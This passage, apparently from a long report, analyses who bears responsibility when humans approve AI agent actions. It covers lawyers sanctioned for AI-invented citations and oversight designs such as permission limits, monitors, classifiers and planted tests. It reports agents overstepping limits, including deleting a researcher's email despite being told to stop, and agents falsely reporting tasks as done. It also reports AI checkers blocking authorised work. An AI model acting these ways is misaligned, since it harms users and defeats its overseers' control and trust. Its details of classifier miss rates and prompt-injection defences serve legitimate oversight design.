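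The cold-storage company can withdraw the agent's access to the compressors at any time, even just after the engineer approves an action. Goods take hours to spoil, so a company with a temperature alarm can still intervene long after the approval. Although the approver is the last person asked about an action, someone else can often stop it afterward.

Even if missing information excuses an engineer who sees only "apply profile B", it does not excuse the manager. The company could reply that the manager, at home in bed, did not know the sixtieth command was coming. But the manager only needed to know that the agent could stop the compressors, and could have checked this on any day since the company installed it.

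Some actions leave the company no time to step in. Once an agent has sent a confidential file or made an irreversible payment, withdrawing its permissions won't undo the action. In those cases the approver really is the last person who can stop it, although the company could have set a limit earlier.

### Who suffers when the employer pays

It matters whether people blame the approver, even though employers usually pay for their employees' mistakes, because an employer can't serve an employee's sentence or take over a damaged reputation. After the Tempe crash, for example, the operator got a criminal record even though Uber paid a settlement.

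Making the employer pay may not get the problem fixed. Dismissing the engineer is quick and looks like a response, while removing the agent's access to the compressors means redesigning the maintenance process and admitting that the old one was unsafe. A company that expects to pay for the next loss has a reason to remove that access, but a manager who chose the agent's permissions has a personal reason to dismiss the engineer instead.

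### Inattention and who caused it

If the sixtieth prompt plainly said "stop all compressors", an engineer who stopped reading at the twentieth can't complain that it was impossible to judge. Like Salmond's drunk carter, the engineer may have caused their own incapacity. This is a good objection to the claim that approvers often couldn't have spotted the danger, but its strength depends on who set the pace and number of prompts.

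Suppose each prompt takes two minutes to read and check, so sixty prompts take two hours. If the company allows one hour for the session, even a diligent engineer can check only half of them. The company caused the other thirty to go unread, perhaps along with a developer whose default settings produced too many prompts. But if the company allowed three hours, and the engineer left prompts unread by running several sessions at once to get home early, then the engineer was the cause.

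An overloaded engineer may still be partly at fault, because approving an unread prompt gives the company the false impression that someone has checked it. The engineer could have told a manager that the schedule was impossible, or left some prompts unanswered. If the manager already knew and told the engineer to carry on, there was no false impression and the fault is the manager's.

An engineer's attention can also fade without the engineer deciding to stop reading, or perhaps even noticing. The company can see from its logs when an engineer's answers are getting faster, so it is better placed to spot the decline and bring in someone else.

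### Answering without being at fault

Suppose the company and the developer pay for the loss and take the blame because they could have prevented it most easily. The customer might still want to hear from the person who approved the action. Holding people responsible is meant to prevent harm, but also to give victims someone who must answer to them. A rule based only on who could best have prevented the harm leaves out the second purpose.

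The philosopher Maximilian Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that people can owe such an answer without having done anything wrong. He calls this strict moral answerability. A person is answerable in this sense if they caused or contributed to a harm and already had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind.

Kiener's main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver who is driving carefully runs over a child through bad luck. Like every driver, he had an obligation to guard against hitting people, and he met it. Kiener thinks the child's parents may still ask him to explain what happened, show that he took care and acknowledge his part in it. A short answer may be enough, but the driver must not dismiss the death as bad luck that has nothing to do with him.

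To explain why, Kiener borrows the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason does not disappear when we fail to act on it. A parent who fails to take the children to the beach today has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. The driver can no longer protect the child, but he can do the next best thing, which includes answering to the family. Refusing to answer would harm them further, because it would treat their loss as unimportant. Kiener presents this as the best explanation of our reaction to such cases but admits that the argument is not conclusive. Kiener (2025) defends it at book length.

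Answerability differs from strict liability, the legal rule that makes people pay or accept punishment however careful they were. A person who is strictly answerable must explain their conduct, but can escape blame by showing that they took care. Baum and colleagues write that the explanation may be a justification, which denies that the conduct was wrong, or an excuse, which admits the wrong but shows why blame would be unfair. An engineer who approved a routine-looking restart might justify it by saying that any competent colleague would have done the same. An engineer who misread the prompt because the company had cut short their training would have something closer to an excuse.

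The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people are answerable for an act only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against it. The driver had none, because he could not have foreseen the accident. Baum and colleagues reply that he had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against accidents in general. This reply fits the company and the developer well, since both had months to prepare, but it fits the engineer less well if somebody else chose the permissions, the prompts and the schedule. The engineer's only earlier opportunity may have been to ask whether the prompts would show what the commands did.

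Many people will owe an answer for the same loss. Kiener imagines a self-driving car whose software, written by Carol, sometimes speeds up when it mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Its owner, Dan, has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip badly in the wet. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused a crash alone, but together they do. Carol and Dan must both answer for the whole crash, because answerability, unlike damages, is not a fixed amount to divide. In the cold-storage case, the engineer can explain what was on the screen, the manager can explain why the agent had access to the compressors, and the developer can explain why the prompt hid the consequence. A colleague who would have approved the command if the engineer had refused contributed nothing to this loss and does not have to answer for it.

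Kiener accepts that this creates a dilemma. Victims can't realistically question everybody who contributed, but singling out one person would be arbitrary and unjust. Choosing the approver because their name is in the log would be unjust in this way. One way out is for someone to volunteer. If the warehouse's director offers to answer for the loss, the customer can fairly question the director. An engineer whose contract requires them to volunteer is in a different position, because the company has singled them out.

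Employers could also misuse the idea by making junior staff explain decisions they had no part in. Kiener's conditions offer some protection. They would not make the bank workers answerable for the automated refusal they had to explain, because the workers had not contributed to it. Kiener also suggests that a fair practice of answering might remove the need for blame. That seems too hopeful if an engineer read a clear warning and didn't care, but Kiener allows blame when the answers reveal fault.

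### Lawyers who signed for invented cases

Courts have been strict with lawyers who sign documents citing cases that an AI invented. In one patent dispute, the retailer Overstock asked the court to exclude testimony from an expert for Lexos, the company suing it. *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (District of Kansas, 2026), the ruling on how Lexos's lawyers responded, describes a failure of human sign-off in unusual detail.

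Sandeep Seth, who had practised law for more than thirty years, asked ChatGPT for cases that would help keep the expert's testimony. In one request he told it to act as a judge and write an order in his client's favour. He put the results into the brief without checking them. The court found eleven misstatements of legal authority, including made-up quotations and a fictional case against the city of Topeka. That case's number belonged to a Social Security appeal that the same judge had handled.

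Five lawyers signed the brief, but only Seth knew that ChatGPT had been used. Christopher Joe, the lead lawyer and head of his firm, never looked at the brief. His colleague Kenneth Kula, who was on holiday abroad when it was filed, didn't look at it either. David Cooper, the local lawyer who filed it, received it on the day it was due and read it without checking the citations. Michael Doell, the most junior, added exhibit numbers and corrected typos, and nobody expected him to question Seth's research.

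Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, lawyers who sign a document certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law behind it. The federal district court in Kansas held that lawyers can't delegate this duty and that good faith does not excuse neglecting it. Two lawyers, Joe and Kula, could easily have avoided the violation, because they "did not have to sign".

The court found that all five had broken the rule but set the penalties according to their relative fault. Seth had to pay $5,000, lost his permission to appear in the case and had to report himself to the authorities that license him. Joe and Kula had to pay $3,000 each. SC Lawyers Weekly reports that the fines ranged from $1,000 to $5,000, so Cooper's must have been $1,000. Doell paid nothing, because his superiors had put him in an "untenable position". The court also ordered Joe to introduce checks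 at his firm, which had banned AI but had no adequate way to verify its filings.

These lawyers had nearly everything that the cold-storage engineer may lack. They knew how to read a case, and looking up a citation takes minutes in a database independent of the AI's account. Seth wrote his first draft nine days before the deadline. His mother and aunt were in hospital at the time, and the judge was sympathetic but noted that he could have asked for an extension or for help from his colleagues. Cooper could have stopped the brief, at least for a while, by refusing, since lawyers from outside the district needed local counsel to file it. The law was also already clear that each of them had to personally check what they signed.

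An engineer can decline to approve a command, just as Joe and Kula could have declined to sign. But leaving two names off a brief that other lawyers were signing would have done the client almost no harm, whereas an engineer who refuses every unclear prompt stops the maintenance.

Lawyers' checks are also becoming harder. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions, Incorporated*, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) observes that AI errors are now often false quotations or statements attached to real cases, which are harder to recognise than invented cases. Confirming that a case exists is no longer enough. According to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, another federal appeals court wrote that a competent lawyer "must also read and reason". Lawyers can still do this, but it takes far longer than a database search.

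### Penalties for evasive answers

Courts also expect the signer to explain what happened, which resembles Kiener's answerability. The Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations* describes a case in which the judges demanded that the lawyers say who had written the briefs, whether they had used AI and how they had checked the citations. The judges held that lawyer-client confidentiality did not excuse the lawyers from answering.

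In *Fletcher*, the only lawyer who had signed a brief with sixteen invented quotations first said that she had relied on public versions of the cases. She did not admit using AI until the court asked directly, and Elrod fined her $2,500 for failing to check the brief and for giving evasive answers. In *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit suspended two immigration lawyers for six months. They had blamed typing errors and repeatedly denied that AI was responsible, according to the ABA Journal's *Attorneys' lack of candor over AI errors leads to stricter sanctions*. Varona (2026), in *9th Circ. Suspends 2 Attys For 6 Months Over AI Hallucinations*, adds that they had not checked citations supplied by unlicensed brief writers.

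Failing to answer honestly about a mistake is a separate wrong from making it. An engineer who was not careless could still deserve blame for hiding or altering the log afterwards. But people answer more honestly when they won't lose their jobs for it, so a company that punishes every mistaken approval will probably learn less about what went wrong.

### The case for a named signer

Requiring one named person to sign makes it clear beforehand who must check the work. The *Lexos* brief went wrong partly because four of the five signers left the checking to somebody else. Kula thought Seth was responsible, and Cooper relied on Seth and Doell. Seth meant to check the citations before filing but never did. Although all five were fully responsible, none of them checked. One of the other four might have done so if he had known that the job was his alone.

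A named signer also can't escape responsibility by saying that the AI did it. *Today's AI sanctions case* (2025) quotes a California appeal court that fined a lawyer $7,500 for a brief with invented quotations. The court held that the lawyer who signs a brief is responsible for its contents, whether the mistakes came from AI or from some other way of drafting.

The evidence on deterrence is less encouraging. By February 2026, a database cited in *Fletcher* had recorded 239 cases of American lawyers filing AI-invented material, and Elrod wrote that the problem was "getting worse—not better". The UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* counts more than 220 cases in federal courts in the first three months of 2026. *Harboring No Hallucinations* (Rodriguez, 2026) examines whether Rule 11 can deter this behaviour and calls for amending the rule. These totals can't show that penalties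 have failed, because more lawyers now use AI, more opponents look for its mistakes, and nobody counts the briefs that lawyers checked for fear of a fine.

Deterrence also works only if the signer can do something useful in response. A lawyer who fears blame can look up the case, but an engineer who sees a cryptic service name may have nowhere to look it up.

These arguments also don't require the signer to be the person who approves each command. The manager who gives the agent access to the compressors could sign for that decision, and would have more time and better information than the person approving each command. Naming a signer doesn't necessarily protect the organisation. Mealey's' *AI-Fake Cites Net New York Attorney, Firm $10,500 In Sanctions* (2026) reports that a New York court fined a lawyer $8,000 and his firm $2,500.

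### Clear attribution against deep involvement

A named signer makes it easiest to assign responsibility when that person has little influence on the outcome. Chiodo and colleagues argue this formally. They describe a system with a human in it as an "oracle machine", a program that pauses at certain points, gets an answer from an outside source (here, the person) and continues with that answer.

A person's contribution is easy to identify when they answer a single yes-or-no prompt, because they either allow the one possible result or prevent it. It is almost as easy to identify when they make a single choice at the end. But in the back-and-forth of an "involved interaction", each answer can change what the program does and which question comes next. Twenty yes-or-no answers allow about a million different paths, and a log records only the one taken. To find out how much any one answer mattered,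 someone would have to know where the other answer would have led.

Chiodo and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is unavoidable. More involvement gives people more influence and more chances to notice a problem, but makes it harder to trace a bad result to any one contribution. A company that mainly wants a clear record of who was responsible may therefore prefer a yes-or-no prompt, even if working through the plan with an engineer would protect the goods better.

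"Unavoidable" may be too strong for everyday disputes. Courts can divide fault without reconstructing every alternative path, and a discussion in which an engineer questioned the plan may reveal more about their care than a single click of approval. Chiodo and colleagues themselves suggest borrowing from British cases about workers who developed cancer after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. Nobody could tell whose fibres had caused the disease, so the court made each employer liable for damages in proportion to its share of the exposure. Courts could similarly divide the loss from an agent's mistake by how much each party had added to the risk, although the risk from a bad permission setting is harder to measure than years of asbestos exposure.

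### A test for blaming the approver

Blaming an approver is justified when the answer to all of these questions is yes:

1. Would a person with the training the job required have recognised the danger by reading the screen and making the checks available?
2. Did the approver have that training, and enough time to do this alongside the other requests?
3. Could the approver have refused without a serious penalty, and would refusing probably have prevented the harm?
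4. Did the approver fail to take the care that these conditions allowed?

Approvers can't benefit from obstacles they created themselves. If an engineer muted the alarm, lied about their training or took on extra sessions to finish early, the test applies as if they had not done so. Obstacles that the company or developer created count in the engineer's favour.

Chiodo and colleagues are reluctant to hold the human solely liable unless that person acted with malice or serious negligence. That standard is sensible for sole liability, but ordinary carelessness can still justify some blame, provided that the approver does not also take everyone else's share.

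Seth and Cooper meet all four conditions, but Doell does not, because a junior lawyer might have suffered serious consequences for refusing to sign a senior colleague's work. The engineer who had ten minutes to consider "stop all compressors" meets all four if refusing was safe and nobody else would have approved the command. The engineer who saw a cryptic service name fails the first condition unless a quick check would have revealed what the name meant. The engineer who had one hour to review two hours' worth of prompts fails the second unless the warning was plain enough to notice at a glance.

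A plain warning at the sixtieth prompt of a reasonably paced session is a harder case. Nearly everyone in Anthropic's experiment approved the dangerous command at that stage, but a common mistake can still be careless. The engineer's blame depends on whether a person who made a proper effort would have noticed the danger, and the experiment did not distinguish testers who never read the command from those who read it and missed the danger. If reading it would have been enough, the engineer deserves some blame. A company deserves more blame than the engineer if it knew how often people miss such warnings and still relied on one click to protect $1,000,000 of goods.

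The company also holds most of the evidence, including the prompt, the response times, the staffing plan and the training records. Before it disciplines the engineer, it should have to show that the answer to each question is yes.

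## Oversight designs that match responsibility to control

Those answers depend mostly on decisions that the company and the developer make before the engineer sees a prompt. They decide what the agent can do without asking, what a request shows, how many requests one person handles, and whether anyone can undo a mistake. Each decision also affects who should have to explain a failure.

### Limits set in advance

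The most direct precaution is to remove the agent's ability to do the damage. This works only if something other than the agent enforces the limit. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. In *Agent-Native Applications*, Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) propose writing an application's permitted behaviour into a specification, including the points where it must pause for a person. Separate software checks the agent's actions against that specification, so safety doesn't depend on the agent restraining itself.

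*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes limits of this kind in software for scientific computing. By default, the agent can edit files in the user's project folders freely but must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory. Those other folders may hold the agent's permission settings, and an edit made without asking could loosen its limits. The agent must also ask before submitting any computing job, even if the user has turned off prompts for routine commands.

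*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends sorting actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. Rules that forbid actions apply first, then rules that allow low-risk ones, and a person decides the rest. Broad categories block safe work, while very narrow ones take a lot of upkeep.

Hossain and colleagues tested an automatic gate on two small open-weight models that had read malicious instructions hidden in their material. The gate reduced the number of runs in which the models carried out a forbidden action from 110 of 240 to 13. It also slightly reduced the number of harmless runs they completed, from 214 of 240 to 206. But the gate blocked anything it could not assess, so when the researchers withheld some of its records, completion of harmless tasks fell to 76.7%.

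People may be reluctant to set firm limits. In Yan's experiment, participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and "never" for only 16. The "never" rules stopped all 31 overreaching actions they covered, but the researcher had sorted those actions into categories by hand. When an AI model did the sorting in a separate test, a "never" rule would have missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked. A warehouse can avoid some of these sorting errors by blocking a specific command to the compressors instead of a category such as "dangerous changes".

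The deployer is responsible for choosing sensible limits, and the developer for making sure the product enforces them. If the cold-storage company never blocked the stop command, it should be held responsible for that omission. If it blocked the command and the product ran it anyway, the developer bears most of the responsibility.

### Approving plans and irreversible actions

Limits can't cover every case, since a warehouse sometimes needs to stop its compressors. In May 2026, researchers, AI companies and government institutes met in Singapore to agree on how to manage the risks of agents. In their guidance, they accept that people cannot approve every action in a long task, and recommend human decisions at defined points, chosen according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. The Singapore government's own framework lists four triggers for approval: high-stakes decisions,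 irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and boundaries that the user has set.

Under the guidance, developers are responsible for building ways for an agent to pause and ask for approval, and deployers for choosing when it should. Developers are also meant to use an agent's track record to decide when it needs fewer approvals. That is reasonable for routine work but risky where a rare error could be disastrous. An agent that has run 1,000 commands without a serious error could still have a rate of serious errors as high as about 0.3% (the upper 95% confidence limit). At that rate, if each error destroyed $1,000,000 of goods, the expected loss would be about $3,000 per command.

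Approving a plan gives a person an earlier and larger say in what an agent does, but the exact commands come later. Hossain and colleagues recommend tying each approval to the exact tool, file and recipient, and checking again if any of them change. A company could extend this to plans by making the agent ask for approval again whenever a command goes beyond what the person approved.

The approver can also have more choices than yes or no. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that let reviewers attach comments or changes to a plan. An engineer could change "apply profile B" to "apply profile B in hall 3 only". An engineer who rewrites a plan is more responsible for it, because they helped make it.

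The timing of a checkpoint matters as much as the choices it offers. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that most agents then in use worked from start to finish and left the user to inspect the result. As Shi and DiFranzo point out, a checkpoint that comes after a payment or a sent message is too late. Of the 63 public papers and documents about agents that they examined, 40 clearly showed which tools the agents used, but only six clearly showed where the checkpoints came. The other systems may have had checkpoints that their makers didn't describe. But a deployer can't plan its oversight around checkpoints it doesn't know about, and a developer that leaves them out of its documentation should answer for the confusion.

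### Staged and reversible execution

Some systems let a command run provisionally. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) uses one in its experiments. The software rolls back any command the approver blocks and tells the agent why, so that the agent can try something else. The paper compares this with YoloFS, which has no approver but produces a summary of changes after every command. Both approaches let people judge what a command did, which is often easier than predicting its effects from its text.

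Some effects of an action can't be undone. Shi and DiFranzo note that a rollback can restore a code repository while a message the agent sent remains public. They found a clear account of recovery in only two of their 63 sources. In the warehouse, restarting the compressors won't safely refreeze thawed fish, but it will protect goods that are still cold. The company could stop the compressors in one hall at a time and have them restart automatically after twenty minutes.

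An engineer may approve a command because the company has promised that it is reversible. If the backup then turns out to be broken, the fault lies mainly with whoever should have tested it.

### Evidence from outside the agent

An approver who sees only the agent's description of its work can't easily catch a mistake in that description. Baum and colleagues cite a study of deployed agents that reported finishing tasks when the computer's state showed they had not.

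The fullest display in Hossain and colleagues' experiment used data from a separate monitor, which recorded the agent's commands, their effects, and where each file came from. If an agent built a report from raw invoices, the monitor marked the report as derived from them, even if the agent had copied only part of the data. The display showed the approver the user's original instruction, the exact action, and a sentence stating the combined effect, with links to the recorded events. Volunteers answered 81.7% of questions about the requests correctly with this display, compared with 57.1% with a short description.

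In a separate test, the monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations and wrongly flagged five of 120 harmless actions. It reported insufficient evidence in eight other cases. When the researchers removed information about where files came from, the detection rate for multi-step violations fell from 86% to 60%.

People may also trust a display like this too much. A confident but wrong summary could mislead them just as the agent's account would, so Hossain and colleagues want to test whether reviewers notice errors deliberately placed in it. Adding more detail isn't a full solution either. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, software practitioners reported that they gave up reading permission information because of time pressure, fatigue or overload. The study recommends making the important parts easier to find.

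For the warehouse, the useful evidence is in the stock records and temperature sensors. If the company lets its stock records fall out of date and the screen shows a full hall as empty, an engineer who relied on the screen has a good excuse.

### Workload caps and planted tests

Better evidence takes longer to read. Volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study needed about twice as long per decision with the fullest display, so sixty decisions would take about 33 minutes instead of 16. If a company improves the display without scheduling more time for decisions, people may stop reading the display.

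The evidence for capping the number of requests is indirect, and Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. A cap can prevent some decline in attention, but it can't make a cryptic prompt clear. It also needs a safe rule for what the agent does once the cap is reached. If the agent waits for another engineer, the goods stay cold, but if it starts approving its own requests, the cap makes matters worse. The manager who sets the schedule is responsible for choosing that rule.

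The company can find out whether its approvers notice danger by planting test items, as Anthropic did in its experiment. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) scores AI reviewers with a method that would also work for people. The score is the average of two rates, the share of wrong items the reviewer rejects and the share of correct items the reviewer accepts. Someone who approves everything scores 50%, as does someone who rejects everything. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers would score about 68% with the short description and 81% with the fullest display.

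Even 81% could cause problems when danger is rare. If five of 1,000 commands were dangerous, an approver who performed like the volunteers with the fullest display would stop about four of the five but also refuse about 141 safe commands. People would probably refuse less often if they knew that most commands were safe, but they might then miss more of the dangerous ones. This is another reason to send a person only a few consequential requests.

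Planted tests are better for judging a system than an individual. An engineer who catches 75% of dangerous requests could easily score from 55% to 95% on twenty test items. With 200 items spread across a team, the likely range narrows to roughly 69% to 81%. A company that knows its approvers miss most dangerous requests can't credibly say after an accident that it relied on them. Companies might avoid testing to avoid having that knowledge, so a court or insurer should count the lack of testing against them.

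### How auto mode checks actions

Claude Code's auto mode hands most of the checking to software. Anthropic describes three tiers. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead, as do actions that the user's narrow rules allow. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead, because version control lets people review and reverse them. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes elsewhere on the computer, goes to a classifier.

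The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to approve an action it should block. It left out the results because attackers can hide instructions in them. A separate program scans the results for attacks. But without the results, if the agent tries to cancel job "abc123", the classifier can't determine whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up.

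The classifier works in two stages. A quick yes-or-no filter errs towards blocking, and a slower stage then reasons about whatever the filter flagged. In March 2026, Anthropic reported these results:

| | Harmless real actions blocked (of 10,000) | Real overreaching actions missed (of 52) | Simulated data thefts missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

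Fifty-two cases is a small sample, so the true miss rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified the user as having consented to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the code's shared history.

The table also shows that Anthropic chose to miss more overreaching actions in order to interrupt people less, and a developer should answer for a choice like that. The quick filter alone would have missed far fewer of these actions, but it would have blocked 850 of the 10,000 harmless ones instead of 40. *DelegationBench* (2026) reports that other AI checkers leaned towards caution in an earlier test, holding up authorised work far more often than they allowed unsafe work.

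In August, Anthropic announced that changes made after a test by the safety company Apollo Research had reduced the check's miss rate on simulated attacks from 12% to 7%. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) mentions a similar product, OpenAI's Codex Auto-review. By November 2026, interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

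When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. After repeated blocks, a person is brought in, or the process ends if nobody is available. This escalation helps an agent that is repeatedly blocked, but it does nothing about the 17%, because actions that the classifier wrongly allows never reach a person. Hossain and colleagues suggest a different trigger, in which software sends a person the cases it can't assess and identifies the missing evidence.

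It may be important to tell reviewers why a case needs attention. In Yan's experiment, people were no stricter about overreaching actions when an AI model had escalated those actions for review. The escalated requests looked like any others and gave no reason for the escalation.

### Who answers when the check misses

Suppose the classifier lets the maintenance agent stop the compressors. No engineer approved the action, so there is no approver to blame. The engineer who started the session is still nearby, as in the Kiro outage, but is at fault only for something specific, such as giving a reckless instruction or switching to auto mode against company rules.

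The developer built the classifier, measured its errors and decided how many to accept, but that doesn't make every miss negligent. A 17% miss rate may be acceptable for an agent editing code that people can restore, but careless for one that controls $1,000,000 of frozen food. A deployer that ignores Anthropic's advice to have people review high-stakes changes takes on a larger share of the fault.

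The deployer also has controls of its own. It can tell the classifier which systems to trust, add categories of action to block and write exceptions. It can also list actions to forbid even when a user asks for them. If the warehouse company left the compressors off that list, the company is responsible for the omission.

If the approval click is removed, a customer who sues can no longer rely on an employee's careless approval. The customer would have to show that the company was careless in choosing the mode and permissions, or that the product was defective. Both are harder to prove than a click in a log, but they concern the decisions that could have prevented the loss.

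### Anticipatory oversight

Baum and colleagues give a general account of how people can control an agent before it acts. The person who delegates the work writes a "normative agenda", which states the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, and when it must hand a decision back. The agenda also sets out the values and duties that should guide the agent in cases the rules don't cover.

Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's email. It declines many meetings, each for a good reason, but over a week most of the people it turns away are students who need supervision. The leader would object to that pattern but might have approved each refusal individually. Similarly, a refrigerated hall might withstand one short shutdown but not ten in a night.

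In a repeating cycle, the leader specifies the agenda, the agent acts, and the leader inspects the record and revises the agenda. Inspection can reveal commitments the leader had never thought to write down, such as giving priority to students. Oversight is still partly reactive, because the agenda includes rules for when the agent must stop and ask.

Four kinds of failure can occur, and they call for answers from different people. The warehouse examples here are additions.

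| Failure | Warehouse example | Who must answer |
|---|---|---|
| Specification: the agenda leaves out something important | The company never tells the agent to keep occupied halls cold | The person who set the agenda |
| Translation: the software can't turn the agenda into something the agent can follow | The product reduces "keep occupied halls cold" to a list of commands that omits "apply profile B" | The provider, usually the developer |
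| Compliance: the agent acts against the agenda | The agent stops the compressors despite a working rule | The provider |
| Inspection: nobody checks the record against the agenda | The log shows repeated shutdowns, but nobody reads it | The person who skipped the check, or the provider if the log was unreadable |

When several of these failures happen together, more than one party is fully answerable. Baum and colleagues treat who pays for the damage as a separate question and leave it to the law.

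They consider the objection that agendas and inspection records could create an illusion of control, because a company might produce the documents without changing anything the agent does. They reply that a real agenda gives reasons, a real inspection looks for patterns across many actions, and the person in charge is responsible whether or not the paperwork is in order. They admit that this only makes empty oversight easier to recognise. Planted tests would help, since a company can't pass them with paperwork alone.

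Luck is another worry, because two careful people might write equally good agendas and only one agenda might happen to cover the case that arises. Baum and colleagues reply that both people must answer for harm within their roles, but the unlucky one may have a good excuse. Luck can therefore affect who is questioned about a harm without making that person at fault.

The approach also takes time and support that an employer may not provide, and an employee may have to write the employer's bad policies into the agenda. Baum and colleagues accept these limits and say that institutions must supply the conditions. Their account covers only one person supervising one or more agents, so applying it to a whole company extends it beyond that scope. They think companies should postpone using any high-risk system that can't hold a suitable agenda, produce readable records and take up revisions, and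 they doubt that current systems meet this standard.

Responsibilities can also shift after deployment. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska et al., 2026) reports on a workshop where thirty experts discussed this problem. It calls for models that state who controls each part of an agent's work and when the duty to monitor or intervene passes to someone else. For example, if a developer updates the maintenance agent overnight, someone has to check that it still obeys the warehouse's limits. Unless the parties agree beforehand who will check, each may assume the other has done it.

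### When a second signature helps

Amazon responded to a series of outages by requiring senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes. A rule like this helps if the second person catches mistakes that the first one misses. If two reviewers each independently catch 50% of dangerous commands, together they catch 75%. But if each relaxes because the other is there, and catches only 25%, together they catch about 44%. That is less than one attentive reviewer would catch alone, though the company would have two people to blame. Something like this happened with the *Lexos* brief, which five lawyers signed without any of them checking the citations.

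Two people who read the same misleading screen tend to make the same mistake. A second signature adds more when the second person looks at different evidence, has different knowledge and decides before hearing the first person's answer. In the warehouse, an engineer could judge whether a shutdown is technically necessary while a stock controller visits the hall to see whether it is empty. Each would then be responsible for a question they could answer.

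The company can measure the benefit of a second signature by giving both reviewers the same planted dangerous requests. If the first reviewer misses 40 of 100 and the second catches 20 of those 40, the second review is useful. If the second catches only two, the company should change what that reviewer sees or drop the requirement. Seniority alone is a poor reason to keep it, because a senior engineer with thirty requests waiting may know no more about any of them than the person who signed first.

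### The cold-storage company, redesigned

The company could combine these measures. It would let the agent read sensors and carry out routine maintenance within set limits, which would remove most of the sixty prompts. An engineer would approve the plan at the start. To stop a compressor, the agent would have to make a separate request, which would show the engineer the hall, its temperature and its contents, using data from the company's own systems.

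The engineer alone could approve a stop of up to twenty minutes, after which the compressors would restart automatically. For a longer stop, the stock controller would also have to visit the hall and confirm that it was empty. A technician repairing a compressor could lock it off by hand, since an automatic restart might injure them, but only once the hall was empty. The engineer would handle no more than six stop requests in a shift, and any others would wait. Each month the company would plant test requests and read the logs for patterns.

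Suppose the agent wrongly asks for a long stop in a hall containing $1,000,000 of goods. An engineer who performed like Anthropic's testers after fifty prompts would approve it 95% of the time, for an expected loss of $950,000, while one who performed like the volunteers with the fullest display would approve it 24.2% of the time, for an expected loss of $242,000. If the stock controller wrongly reported an empty hall 5% of the time, independently of the second engineer's mistakes, the expected loss would fall to about $12,100. The 5% is a guess, but the stock controller's walk would still be worthwhile if the true figure were several times higher.

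The shares of responsibility would then depend on which part failed. These percentages are illustrative, like the 20%, 60% and 20% in the original case.

| What went wrong | Developer | Company's own decisions | Engineer | Stock controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design: careless approval at the sixtieth prompt | 20% | 60% | 20% | None |
| The agent switches off the restart timer, although the company had blocked that command | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
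| The stock controller reports an empty hall without visiting it | 0% | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| The engineer switches off the restart timer to save time | 0% | 20% | 80% | 0% |

The company keeps 10% in the second case because it relied on the product's block when it could have put the timer on a separate circuit. It keeps 20% in the last two cases because it let one employee's shortcut defeat the safeguard.

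The engineer's share can rise from 20% to 80% under the better design, because a clear screen, enough time and a safe way to refuse leave much less excuse for a deliberate shortcut. The company would still owe the customer the full $1,000,000 in both cases involving an employee's shortcut, because it is liable for its employees' negligence. In the case of the blocked command, the developer would owe $900,000 where liability is several, unless its contract required the company to reimburse it. A company should therefore check the indemnity clause before signing, even if it has paid for all these safeguards.
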